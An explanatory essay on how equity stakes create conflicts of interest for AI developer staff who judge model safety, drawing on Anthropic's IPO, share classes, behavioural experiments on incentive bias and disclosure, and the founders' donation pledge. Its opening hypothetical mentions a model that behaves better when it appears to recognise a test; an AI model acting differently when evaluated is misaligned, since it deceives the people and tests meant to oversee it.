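# Giving Up Equity to Reduce Conflicts of Interest at AI Developers

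## How shares in an AI company create a conflict of interest

Companies that develop advanced AI pay their founders and many of their staff partly in equity, which is ownership in the company, usually held as shares. Some of these people also judge how dangerous the company's systems are and decide whether to build, release or hold back a model, and the value of their shares can depend on these judgements and decisions. Some founders and employees have promised to donate their equity, turned it down, accepted a cap on its returns, sold it or forfeited it. Their reasons vary, and observers disagree about whether a smaller stake makes anyone's judgement about AI risk more trustworthy.

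Suppose a manager at an AI developer must recommend whether to release a new model on schedule. Testers have seen the model behave better when it appears to recognise a test, and the manager could ask for three more months to find out why. During the delay, a competitor would probably win customers and the developer's share price would probably fall. The manager has a good salary, but most of what they own is company stock. Developers do face choices like this. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an August report for the news site Axios, noted that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited access to its most cyber-capable model, Mythos, because of safety concerns.

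### How staff come to hold shares

Start-ups adopted equity pay because it costs little cash and gives staff a reason to want the company to grow. The large AI developers now pay high salaries as well. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertised base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, with equity on top. The equity usually comes as restricted stock units (promises to deliver shares later) or options (rights to buy shares at a preset price).

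Equity vests when an employee has earned it, normally by staying at the company for a set time. Employees who leave ordinarily keep their vested equity and lose the rest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios that staff there must stay six months before their stock vests. Coxon had stayed four months, according to a second *Scoop* by Mills (2026), and so left with no Anthropic shares.

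Vested shares can still be hard to sell. Under US law, most staff shares are "restricted securities". *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for share prospectuses, states that holders may sell such securities to the public only after registration or under a specific exemption. Staff of a private company can therefore hold valuable shares for years before they can easily sell them. Some companies address this with a tender offer, an organised sale of staff shares to approved buyers. Caproasia, a financial news site, noted reports in February 2026 that Anthropic was planning an employee share sale at a valuation of $350 billion.

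An initial public offering (IPO) lists a company's shares on a stock market, where anyone can buy them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed in November 2026 and ended its first day worth about $1.76 trillion. That was about five times its February valuation, although each share rose by less because the company had issued new ones. An employee who kept all their shares over those nine months ended up with much more money at stake in the company, without deciding to invest more.

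When a company lists its shares, most insiders have agreed to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. On the first trading day, current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares. Up to 303 million more, from all classes of locked-up holder, can be sold from 15 December and the same number from 5 January, followed by 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow the annual results, and the releases continue through the next year. Until their own date arrives, holders continue to make decisions about models but cannot reduce their stake by selling.

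### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors who take money from drug companies also test and prescribe drugs. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) distinguishes primary interests from secondary ones. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional might want, such as financial gain. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one.

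Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, emphasizes reliability. His *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"* describes someone who is supposed to judge on another's behalf but has a connection or interest that makes them less likely to judge correctly. The two definitions cover mostly the same cases, but Davis's draws attention to whom the person is judging for, which matters a good deal for AI companies.

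In an ordinary company, managers work for the shareholders, and paying managers in shares is supposed to align their interests. Those shares create a conflict when managers must also consider other people's interests. Anthropic has a legal duty of this kind. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells stock to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. The company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A manager who owns shares has to weigh all three while having a personal financial stake in the first.

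Neither definition requires that anyone has judged badly. In a later restatement, *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) insisted that a conflict is a set of circumstances, not an event, so it exists whether or not the money has swayed anybody. Thompson regards letting the money sway a decision as a different and worse offence. Saying that a safety researcher with $10 million in shares has a conflict of interest therefore describes the researcher's position without accusing the researcher of anything.

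People with a conflict of interest often say that others should judge them by their record, or judge the decision itself. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter that builds on Thompson's work, argues that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that people competent to assess a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side, and whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the person who decided. Releasing a model on ambiguous test results looks like one of these close calls.

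Anthropic has tried to examine applicants' motives directly. One applicant told Mills about being asked in an interview how they would react if Anthropic gave up on AI for the sake of safety and its stock fell to zero as a result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. The interview question may put off some people who care mainly about money, but it seems to be a weak test, because candidates know which answer the company would like and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

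Thompson measures the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm could follow. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to the professional's usual income, when the relationship is long and close, and when the professional has wide discretion. The harm is more serious when more people bear the consequences and when nobody independent reviews the decision. Senior staff at an AI developer meet most of these conditions. A $10 million holding equals 25 to 31 years of pay at the base salaries Fore found. Equity ties its owner to the company for years, and staff have wide discretion because there is no settled method yet for deciding that a model is safe enough. Anthropic warns in its own prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*,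 called highly unusual for a company selling stock.

Review is harder for outsiders to assess. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) pointed out that the filing shows who can pause a release, and urged investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

Thompson's list of secondary interests includes professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends, as well as money. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, though Thompson does not think it more corrupting than the others. A manager who gave up all their shares would still have a career and colleagues at the company.

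### Temptation, belief and the company's hold

A financial stake can affect a person's conduct in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar form of conflict is temptation. The manager correctly believes that the model needs three more months, but recommends releasing it anyway because delay would be expensive. A smaller stake gives the manager less reason to do this.

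A stake can also change what the person believes. The manager might read the odd test results, find the harmless explanation more convincing, and recommend release in good faith, so being sincere doesn't prevent the problem. *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest, and Proper Exercise of Judgment* (Valsan, 2016) draws on cognitive psychology to argue that personal interests interfere with judgement in unpredictable ways, even when people honestly try to set them aside. The National Academies chapter cites social science research suggesting that people can be influenced without knowing it, and that even small gifts may affect decisions. If so, cutting a holding from $10 million to $1 million might remove much less than nine-tenths of the bias. There are experiments on this question.

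Equity also gives a company leverage over the holder if the company controls when it vests, whether the holder can sell it, or whether they keep it after leaving. The manager may judge correctly and recommend delay, but lose the argument and then say nothing in public for fear of losing the shares. The best-known example is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whose exit agreements, disclosed in 2024, put departing staff's vested equity at risk unless they promised not to criticise the company. Promising to give the shares to charity does not reduce this leverage, because the company can still cancel shares the holder intends to donate.

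### Putting a number on exposure

Exposure is the amount a person gains or loses when the share price moves. A simple formula gives its size:

exposure = value of shares kept × proportional price change × (1 − tax rate)

Suppose an employee keeps $10 million in shares and expects a decision to delay a model to cut the share price by 10%. At an illustrative tax rate of 30% (actual rates depend on where the employee lives and how long they have held the shares), the delay would cost the employee $10,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.70 = $700,000 after tax, or roughly two years of the base pay quoted above. If the stock went to zero, as in the interview question, the employee would lose $7 million after tax.

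A 10% move in share price is modest for a newly listed company. According to MarketWatch, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of 21%. Someone who held $10 million in stock at the opening price would have lost about $1.5 million after tax.

The formula understates the exposure of people who hold options. Someone with the right to buy shares at $50 when they trade at $100 has a gain of $50 a share. If the price falls by 10%, to $90, that gain falls by 20%, to $40. But the formula overstates the incentive for most staff, because it ignores how much influence they have over the decision. One engineer among Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees can seldom change whether a model ships, so they have little to gain by slanting an opinion. The incentive is strongest for the few people who have both a large holding and influence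 over the outcome.

Safety measures don't always lower a company's share price. Anthropic lost government contracts after refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and its Claude app then rose to the top of the US app store charts. Mills found it unclear whether choices like this had reduced the company's revenue overall. A shareholder who expects caution to increase sales has a financial reason to be cautious, or at least to appear cautious.

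Shareholders have a financial reason to avoid a disaster, because it would ruin the company. But the employee with $10 million in shares can lose no more than $10 million on them, however much harm falls on other people. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Owning shares may give staff a good incentive to prevent ordinary product failures, but it is least adequate for the largest harms, because most of the loss would fall on people who own no shares.

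### Money and votes

A share normally gives its holder a claim on money (economic rights) and a say in company decisions (voting rights). A company can separate these rights, as Anthropic has done. The cover pages of its S-1 describe five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
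| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Donating or selling stock changes what a person stands to gain from a decision, but may leave their power over that decision untouched. A founder of Anthropic, for example, could give away every Class A share and keep the same say through Class F. Separate share classes also allow people to hold power without a financial stake, as Anthropic intends for the trustees who control Class T. How far that protects the trustees' decisions is open to doubt, because *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

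### Self-binding and the ways to give up a stake

Medicine deals with conflicts of interest mainly through rules that institutions impose. Thompson sorts these rules into disclosure, prohibition and management, which includes selling the holding or placing it in a blind trust. He warns that management amounts to permission unless somebody independent oversees it. Much of what people at AI companies have done about their shares has been voluntary, and a different body of theory fits it better.

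Self-binding means that people limit their own future options or incentives because they do not fully trust their later judgement. The economist Thomas Schelling gave everyday examples, such as putting the alarm clock out of reach of the bed. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) took its title from the sailor who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. Ulysses had to give that order while he could still think clearly. Similarly, if owning a stake changes people's beliefs as well as tempting them, a shareholder who waits until the release decision may no longer see any reason to be bound. Elster later observed that many supposed cases of self-binding are really cases of some people binding others, which is also true of a limit on returns that a company writes into its employees' contracts.

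The devices differ in how tightly they bind and in what they leave behind:

- A pledge is a public promise to donate, like the promise by Anthropic's co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. The shares stay with the holder until the gift, and a revocable pledge is one that the holder can legally withdraw.
- An irrevocable gift moves the shares out of the holder's ownership for good, often into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor still recommends where the money goes and when. The donor may go on caring about the price, because a higher one pays for more of the causes they value.
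- Refusal means never taking the equity. It prevents exposure from building up, though salary and position remain.
- A cap limits how much a holder can receive. Below the limit the holder gains from a rising price as before, and above it further gains go elsewhere.
- A sale turns shares into cash that no longer depends on the company. It needs a buyer and, during a lock-up or at a private company, permission.
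- Forfeiture is the loss of equity, usually by leaving before it vests. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did still own equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's competitor.

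## Whether removing a financial stake removes the bias

Selling or donating shares ends the owner's financial reward for biased judgement, but the owner may have already spent years reading test results and forming opinions under its influence. Giving up the shares should end the bias at once if the money only tempted the owner to say things they didn't believe, but the bias may persist if the money changed what they believe.

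A direct test would give large financial stakes to a random half of a group of AI safety researchers, take the stakes away after a few years, and compare the judgements of the two halves. Economists and psychologists have tested parts of this design on other people, with far smaller sums. Some experiments varied how early people learned about an incentive, and others withdrew the incentive or had people disclose it.

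### Judging before or after learning of the incentive

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate as the two sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Some pairs learned which side each person would argue before reading the case materials, while others learned this after reading the same materials. The pairs who read first had closer views of a fair outcome and settled more often.

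Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this and related experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and traced the bias to selective evaluation of information. People who already know their side give more weight to the facts that help it. Those who learn their side later have already weighed most of the evidence, so knowing their side has less chance to affect how they read the facts.

Giving advice is closer to what safety staff do. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues paid advisers a commission that depended on which of two investments they recommended to a client. Some advisers learned about the commission before evaluating the investments, and others only after evaluating them privately. Those who learned about it beforehand were more likely to give biased advice. Their beliefs about the investments also shifted, which Gneezy and colleagues took as a sign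 of self-deception.

Both groups could earn the commission, so the desire for money cannot by itself explain the difference between them. An adviser who privately judged one investment to be better before learning of the commission must knowingly mislead the client to recommend the other. If the adviser hears about the commission first, he or she can judge the investment that pays it more favorably, come to prefer it, and recommend it without feeling dishonest.

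The advisers kept giving biased advice when they had only a minimal justification for it, and stopped when the experimenters removed every justification. Decisions about AI models rarely leave one side with so little justification. The manager's odd test results in the earlier example could support either recommendation. A company could reduce this freedom to justify either choice by writing down, before testing starts, which results would delay a release. That would help less if the people writing the criteria already owned shares.

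Both experiments are evidence that the order of events matters. But the incentive stayed in place until the end of each, so they cannot show what happens when someone gives an incentive up.

### Advice after the bonus has ended

Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, tested whether bias persists after an incentive is removed. They paid advisers a bonus for recommending a risky lottery to a less informed client, although the lottery suited only people who like risk. After the bonus ended, the same advisers chose a lottery for themselves and advised a second client, with nothing to gain from either decision except a good result. They chose the risky lottery, and recommended it again, up to six times more often than advisers in a control group who had never been offered a bonus.

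Six is the largest of the differences. Even so, the advisers' choice of the risky lottery for themselves is striking. If the bonus had changed only what they said, they should have gone back to their own preferences as soon as it ended.

Chen and Gesche think the advisers wanted to appear incorruptible, including to themselves. If an adviser recommends the risky lottery when there is a bonus and a safer one when there isn't, the change is evidence that the bonus influenced the first recommendation. Advisers can avoid creating that evidence by recommending the risky lottery again, and they can make their original advice look sincere by choosing the same lottery for themselves.

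If the explanation carries over to AI companies, late divestment (selling or otherwise disposing of a holding) may not remove the bias. Someone who has argued for years that their employer's models are safe enough has a record to defend. Changing their mind soon after selling their shares would suggest that the shares had influenced them all along. They may therefore hold to the old view more firmly than the evidence warrants, probably more so if they argued for it in public. A new reviewer who had never held shares would have no such record to defend.

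In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche (2016) warned that commissions might continue to bias financial advice in Britain even after the Retail Distribution Review banned them. The warning applies to advisers who had worked for commission. Advisers who started after the ban are more like the control group, so a ban might work slowly, as new advisers replace those who had worked for commission.

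The second recommendation came within the same experiment, so it doesn't show whether the bias would have faded over weeks or months. Much of the case against late divestment depends on this single laboratory result.

### Shares for Israeli voters

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018) reports a field experiment in Israel that followed people for much longer. Jha and Shayo recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the March 2015 election, randomly assigned 309 to a control group, and offered the other 1,036 financial assets worth about $50 or $100. The assets tracked the prices of Israeli or Palestinian shares and indexes, or in a few cases those from elsewhere in the region. Some people started with vouchers to buy the assets. The 840 who accepted could trade up to a tenth of their holding each week, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision.

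The political questions came in separate, anonymous surveys. When Jha and Shayo asked participants what researchers could learn from the investment study, only one mentioned the election. This makes it unlikely that people were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The offer of assets raised the vote for parties that supported restarting peace talks with the Palestinians by 4 to 6 percentage points, from 25% in the control group. It reduced the vote for parties sceptical of talks by 4 to 5 points, from 36%.

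Progress towards peace tends to raise share prices in both economies, so the participants might have been voting to increase the value of their assets. To test this, Jha and Shayo closed the holdings of about a third of the treatment group on the weekend before the election, leaving them with no assigned assets on polling day. If financial interest explained the votes, this group should have shifted less than those who still held assets, but it shifted at least as much. On a scale from 0 for a right-wing vote to 1 for a left-wing one, the estimated shift was 0.077 for people whose holdings had closed and 0.038 for people who still had them. Giving people $100 in assets had little more effect than giving them $50.

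In April 2016, about a year after anyone had last held the assigned assets, Jha and Shayo surveyed 943 of the original participants again. Those in the treatment group were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the left.

Jha and Shayo attribute the effect to learning. People in the treatment group knew more about the stock market's recent performance and followed more financial news outlets. They also expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy, though this estimate was less certain. On this account, holding the assets led people to pay attention to economic risks, and they kept what they had learned after they no longer held the assets.

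People who give up a financial stake may keep views they formed while they held it, and those views are not always biased. An AI company employee who owns shares might read more about competitors, customers and regulation, and some of what they learn will be true. Selling the shares would not erase that knowledge, and it should not. But an outsider, and perhaps the employee, cannot easily tell which views rest on that knowledge and which the employee adopted because they suited a shareholder.

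The experiment is weaker evidence about incentives. One vote among millions has almost no chance of changing an election, so a participant with $100 in assets had very little financial reason to vote either way, even before the holdings closed. But an executive who can delay a model may be able to move the share price. Jha and Shayo thought a larger programme could well produce direct incentive effects.

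Jha and Shayo also compared people whose assets had lost value. Those who had to close their holdings before the election, and so took the loss, shifted by 0.084 on the voting scale, while those with similar losses on paper hardly shifted. They suggest that taking a real loss makes people more sensitive to risk. They call this part of their analysis exploratory, but it raises the possibility that selling itself changes people's judgement, depending on the price they get.

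### Disclosing the stake instead

Disclosure is the main alternative to giving up a stake, and it costs the holder much less. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and that some require nothing else. The idea is that listeners who know about an adviser's financial interest will discount the advice by a suitable amount.

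*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins and 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Two groups had advisers with this conflict of interest, and in one of them a note in large bold type told the estimator how the adviser was paid. Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the full results.

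The six jars held $18.16 on average. The advisers also recorded private estimates, and accurate ones earned them extra money.

| Average across the six jars | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
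| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated by $3.32 over their own private estimates when their conflict was hidden, and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more when the conflict was disclosed, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

The groups' private estimates differed little, and the differences were not statistically significant. Most of these advisers apparently knew they were exaggerating, so this was more a case of temptation than of changed belief. But with only 67 advisers, the study could have missed a modest change in belief.

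Disclosure increased the typical error, and individual guesses were widely scattered. The average guess in the table for estimators who knew about the conflict, $18.14, was almost exactly the true figure only by luck, because the students tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice pushed the average up. To address this, Cain ran a second study with 261 people and real house prices, which participants could judge better. Loewenstein and colleagues report that estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

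Disclosure probably made the advice worse for two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty because the listener has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Some advisers did exaggerate to counter the expected discount, but a smaller group became more restrained because they feared that obvious exaggeration would backfire. The evidence on guilt was clearer, as people judged misleading advice to be less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

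Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In another experiment, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers gained if a second person picked the worse of two prize draws. Of the people advised to pick the worse draw, 52% did so when they did not know about the adviser's interest, and 81% did so when the adviser told them about it. Those who were told trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable rejecting it because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. The effect was much weaker when somebody else told them privately. A safety researcher who tells a colleague "I own shares, but I think the model is ready" could make it similarly awkward for the colleague to disagree.

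Loewenstein and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure worked better when listeners could punish biased advisers or had many rounds of feedback from which to learn. People also gave conflicted advice less weight when they received unconflicted advice alongside it. The researchers doubted that punishment or feedback would be practical where bias is hard to identify. This is a serious obstacle for advice about AI risk, because a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe can go uncorrected until one happens.

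Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarizes research on American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both branded and generic. The federal law had little effect on the average payment, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

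The advisers in the coin-jar study could not avoid their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports a very different result when advisers could.

Their task used a grid of 900 dots. Advisers knew how many were filled, but clients saw only nine of the dots. Clients earned $5 for a guess within ten of the right number, while advisers could earn $10 if the client guessed at least 100 too high. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisers could not decline this arrangement. Those who kept it hidden overstated the number by 29 on average, and those who disclosed it overstated the number by 92, so disclosure again made the advice more biased.

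In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could instead choose to be paid $5 if the client was accurate. When nobody would learn of their choice, 63% took the conflicted payment, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. The average suggestion was 62 too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% took the conflicted payment without disclosure, 16% with mandatory disclosure, and 23% when disclosure was voluntary.

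Disclosure helped in these experiments because it led advisers to avoid the conflict. In the second experiment, advisers who refused the conflicted payment earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who took it. Of those who refused, 74% gave an ethical reason.

In that experiment, the advisers who refused the conflict gave nearly accurate advice. When conflicts were not disclosed, their average suggestion was less than one dot from the truth, compared with 99 dots too high for advisers who accepted the conflict. Refusing may not account for the whole difference, because advisers chose for themselves. The more honest ones were presumably more likely to refuse, and they might have given better advice under any payment scheme. The fair comparison is between the disclosure and non-disclosure groups as a whole, because Sah and Loewenstein assigned people to those groups at random.

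The alternative payment also rewarded accuracy. Turning down shares removes one reason for an employee to be biased without giving them a new reason to be accurate, because their salary usually stays the same whether their safety judgements are right or wrong.

### Whether a sacrifice licenses later lapses

People who give up a fortune may feel they have proved their integrity, and then examine their decisions less carefully. Psychologists call this moral licensing, in which a good deed makes later bad behaviour more likely. If the effect were large, it could cancel some of the benefit of giving up a stake.

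Early estimates suggested that moral licensing had a moderate effect. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a difference of 0.31 standard deviations between people who had done a good deed and comparison groups. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. Several attempts to reproduce the effect have failed, including some with large samples.

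A much larger analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, July 2025), combined 115 experiments covering 21,770 participants and found more licensing when other people were watching. An earlier draft of the paper put the overall effect at 0.18 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had done a good deed would behave worse than a random person who had not about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The draft reported strong support for licensing only when participants were observed. This suggests that reputation is the cause, since a small lapse does less damage to the reputation of someone who has just been seen doing good.

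*Influences of past moral behavior* (Ferguson et al., 2024) analyzed 217 effect sizes from 31,242 participants. It found reliable licensing only in studies that measured whether people went on to do something bad, not in those that measured whether they went on to do less good. Slanting a safety report seems to belong with the bad deeds, so this result is less reassuring than the small overall effect.

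Founders who announce that they will give away most of their wealth have a very large audience, and licensing looks strongest when there is an audience. The sacrifice involved may reduce that risk. In *Moral Licensing*, a set of slides on the research, Donnelly (2024) cites evidence that good deeds requiring no sacrifice tend to license later lapses, while those requiring a sacrifice tend to make people behave consistently. Donnelly also warns that researchers do not understand well when each happens. On that evidence, a completed gift of shares should carry less risk of licensing than a promise, because a promise requires little immediate sacrifice.

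Advisers who disclosed their conflict felt freer to exaggerate, and they could still profit by doing so. Someone who has given up their shares may also feel entitled to slant a decision, but they have lost the main financial reason to do so. Licensing therefore seems a minor objection to completed sacrifices, and a somewhat better one to public promises by people who still own the shares.

### Why the date matters

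Two hypothetical employees at an AI company own no shares when they review a new model. One declined equity when she was hired four years ago. The other accepted equity, which grew to $10 million, and gave it away last month. Their exposure is the same under the formula, but the experiments suggest that they may still judge the model differently. The second employee formed his opinions of the company's safety work while he owned the shares, and he has four years of recommendations to stay consistent with.

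Giving up his shares still has some value because it removes the temptation to say something he does not believe, which was most of the problem among the advisers with the coin jars. It should also help more with questions he has not yet considered. If he gives up the shares before the test results for a new model arrive, he can at least read those results without a stake in them. Giving them up after he has read the results and recommended release would do much less to reduce bias in that decision.

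The first employee's position isn't entirely free of bias either. People who join an AI company have usually already decided that its work is worth doing, and she knew what the shares might be worth when she turned them down. Chen and Gesche compared the advisers in their experiment with people who had never been offered a bonus, and nobody refused one. The closest evidence on refusal comes from Sah and Loewenstein, whose advisers chose whether to have a conflict of interest.

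It is unclear how far these findings apply to fortunes. The laboratory advisers mostly competed for $10 or less, on tasks they could finish in one session, and many of the tasks had a right answer. Larger sums could strengthen the bias, because people have more to gain and more to justify. They could also make people more careful, because colleagues and journalists watch wealthy insiders more closely than anyone watches participants in an experiment. None of these studies examined the staff of an AI company, whose judgements about catastrophic risk develop over years and may never be clearly tested.

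Anthropic's lock-up could provide better evidence. A contract sets its release dates, so they do not depend on when an employee changes their mind about AI risk. If staff recorded private risk estimates before and after those dates, researchers could see whether the estimates of those who sold diverged from the estimates of those who kept their shares. The study would involve real money and employees' actual judgements about AI risk, though the comparison would be complicated by the fact that employees choose whether to sell.

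## The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give 80% of their shares to charity. The promised shares were worth $112 billion at the $83 price of the November 2026 share offering. The founders still own nearly all of these shares and can legally keep them, so for now the pledge can improve their judgement only if they have already stopped thinking of the shares as theirs.

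### From hearsay to the prospectus

For about a year, the pledge was known mostly through second-hand accounts from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where their money does the most good. One supporter recalled a passing mention in a long video from December 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then put the pledge in writing in a January 2026 essay. NDTV, an Indian news outlet, quotes him as writing that all the co-founders had pledged to donate "80% of our wealth".

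Anthropic reworded the promise in its October prospectus, writing that each founder had pledged "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). But it also described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

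Wealth and equity are almost the same for a founder who owns little except company stock, but selling shares turns equity into cash, which is still wealth. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) calculates from the final prospectus that each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million. Under the January wording, the founders owe charity 80% of that cash. Under the October wording, they may owe none of it, depending on whether the percentage applies to the shares they held before the offering or to those they have left.

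### A promise about inequality

Amodei said he made the pledge because of the concentration of wealth. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, reports that Amodei warned in an essay of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Amodei noted that Elon Musk's fortune, then nearly $700 billion, already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, before most of AI's economic impact had occurred. He argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help, and he criticised people in the technology industry who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless.

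No founder appears to have offered the pledge as a remedy for biased judgement about AI, and this affects its design. Giving the shares away in ten years' time can still reduce inequality, and there will be more to give if the price has risen. But someone who wants to protect their own judgement has to part with the shares before making the judgements, and should care much less about how much the shares are worth.

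Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave a reason closer to the second kind. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They do not run Anthropic, but Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker they founded, funds a good deal of AI safety work.

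### The arithmetic

*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven founders held about 1.69 billion shares before the offering, roughly a tenth of the company. Their stakes are nearly equal, so the average is a fairly good estimate of each one. The table values each share at $83 and ignores tax.

| | All seven founders | Average founder | Average founder's loss if the price falls 10% |
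|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | $140 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Pledged (80%) | $112 billion | $16 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Kept (20%) | $28 billion | $4 billion | $400 million |

A 10% fall in the value of Anthropic's shares would cost the seven founders $14 billion in total, including $2.8 billion on the shares they intend to keep. A founder who had already given away 80% would still lose 400 times as much as an employee with $10 million in shares, and would have far more say over whether to release a model.

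By the close on 24 November, the share price had fallen 27% from its opening price, to $81.91. Novaknown calculates that this cost each founder about $7 billion on paper. About $1.4 billion of that loss was on the shares they mean to keep.

The value of a percentage pledge also grows with the company, and so does the value of the shares left over. In January, Fore cited a Forbes estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion. By November, the 20% that each founder intends to keep was worth more than that. The January estimate was already out of date, because it left out reported fundraising talks at nearly twice the previous valuation. Even allowing for that, a founder who keeps the promise in full could have about as much money at stake in Anthropic as when the essay appeared.

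Lichtenberg found that Amodei has already given 4.6 million of the shares listed under his name to donor-advised funds. If they count towards the pledge, he has completed about 2.3% of it. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them under proxy agreements.

### What the remaining billions can motivate

Four billion dollars is far more than most people could spend on themselves, but whether the founders still have a serious financial interest in the share price depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them.

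Economists often assume that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so losing a tenth of a fortune hurts equally whatever its size. A founder whose whole fortune was 240 million Anthropic shares worth $20 billion would lose $2 billion if the share price fell 10%. Giving away 80% of the shares would leave 48 million, worth $4 billion, and reduce the loss to $400 million. On the economists' assumption, the smaller loss would hurt just as much, because it is still a tenth of the founder's fortune.

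If the value of an extra dollar falls faster with wealth than a logarithmic function implies, giving most of the money away makes each remaining dollar matter so much more that a 10% fall in the share price hurts the founder more than it would have before the pledge. The pledge makes a falling price hurt less only if that value declines more slowly than the logarithm implies, or if the founder is so rich that extra money makes no difference to them. In the second case, the founder gives up only money they would not have used.

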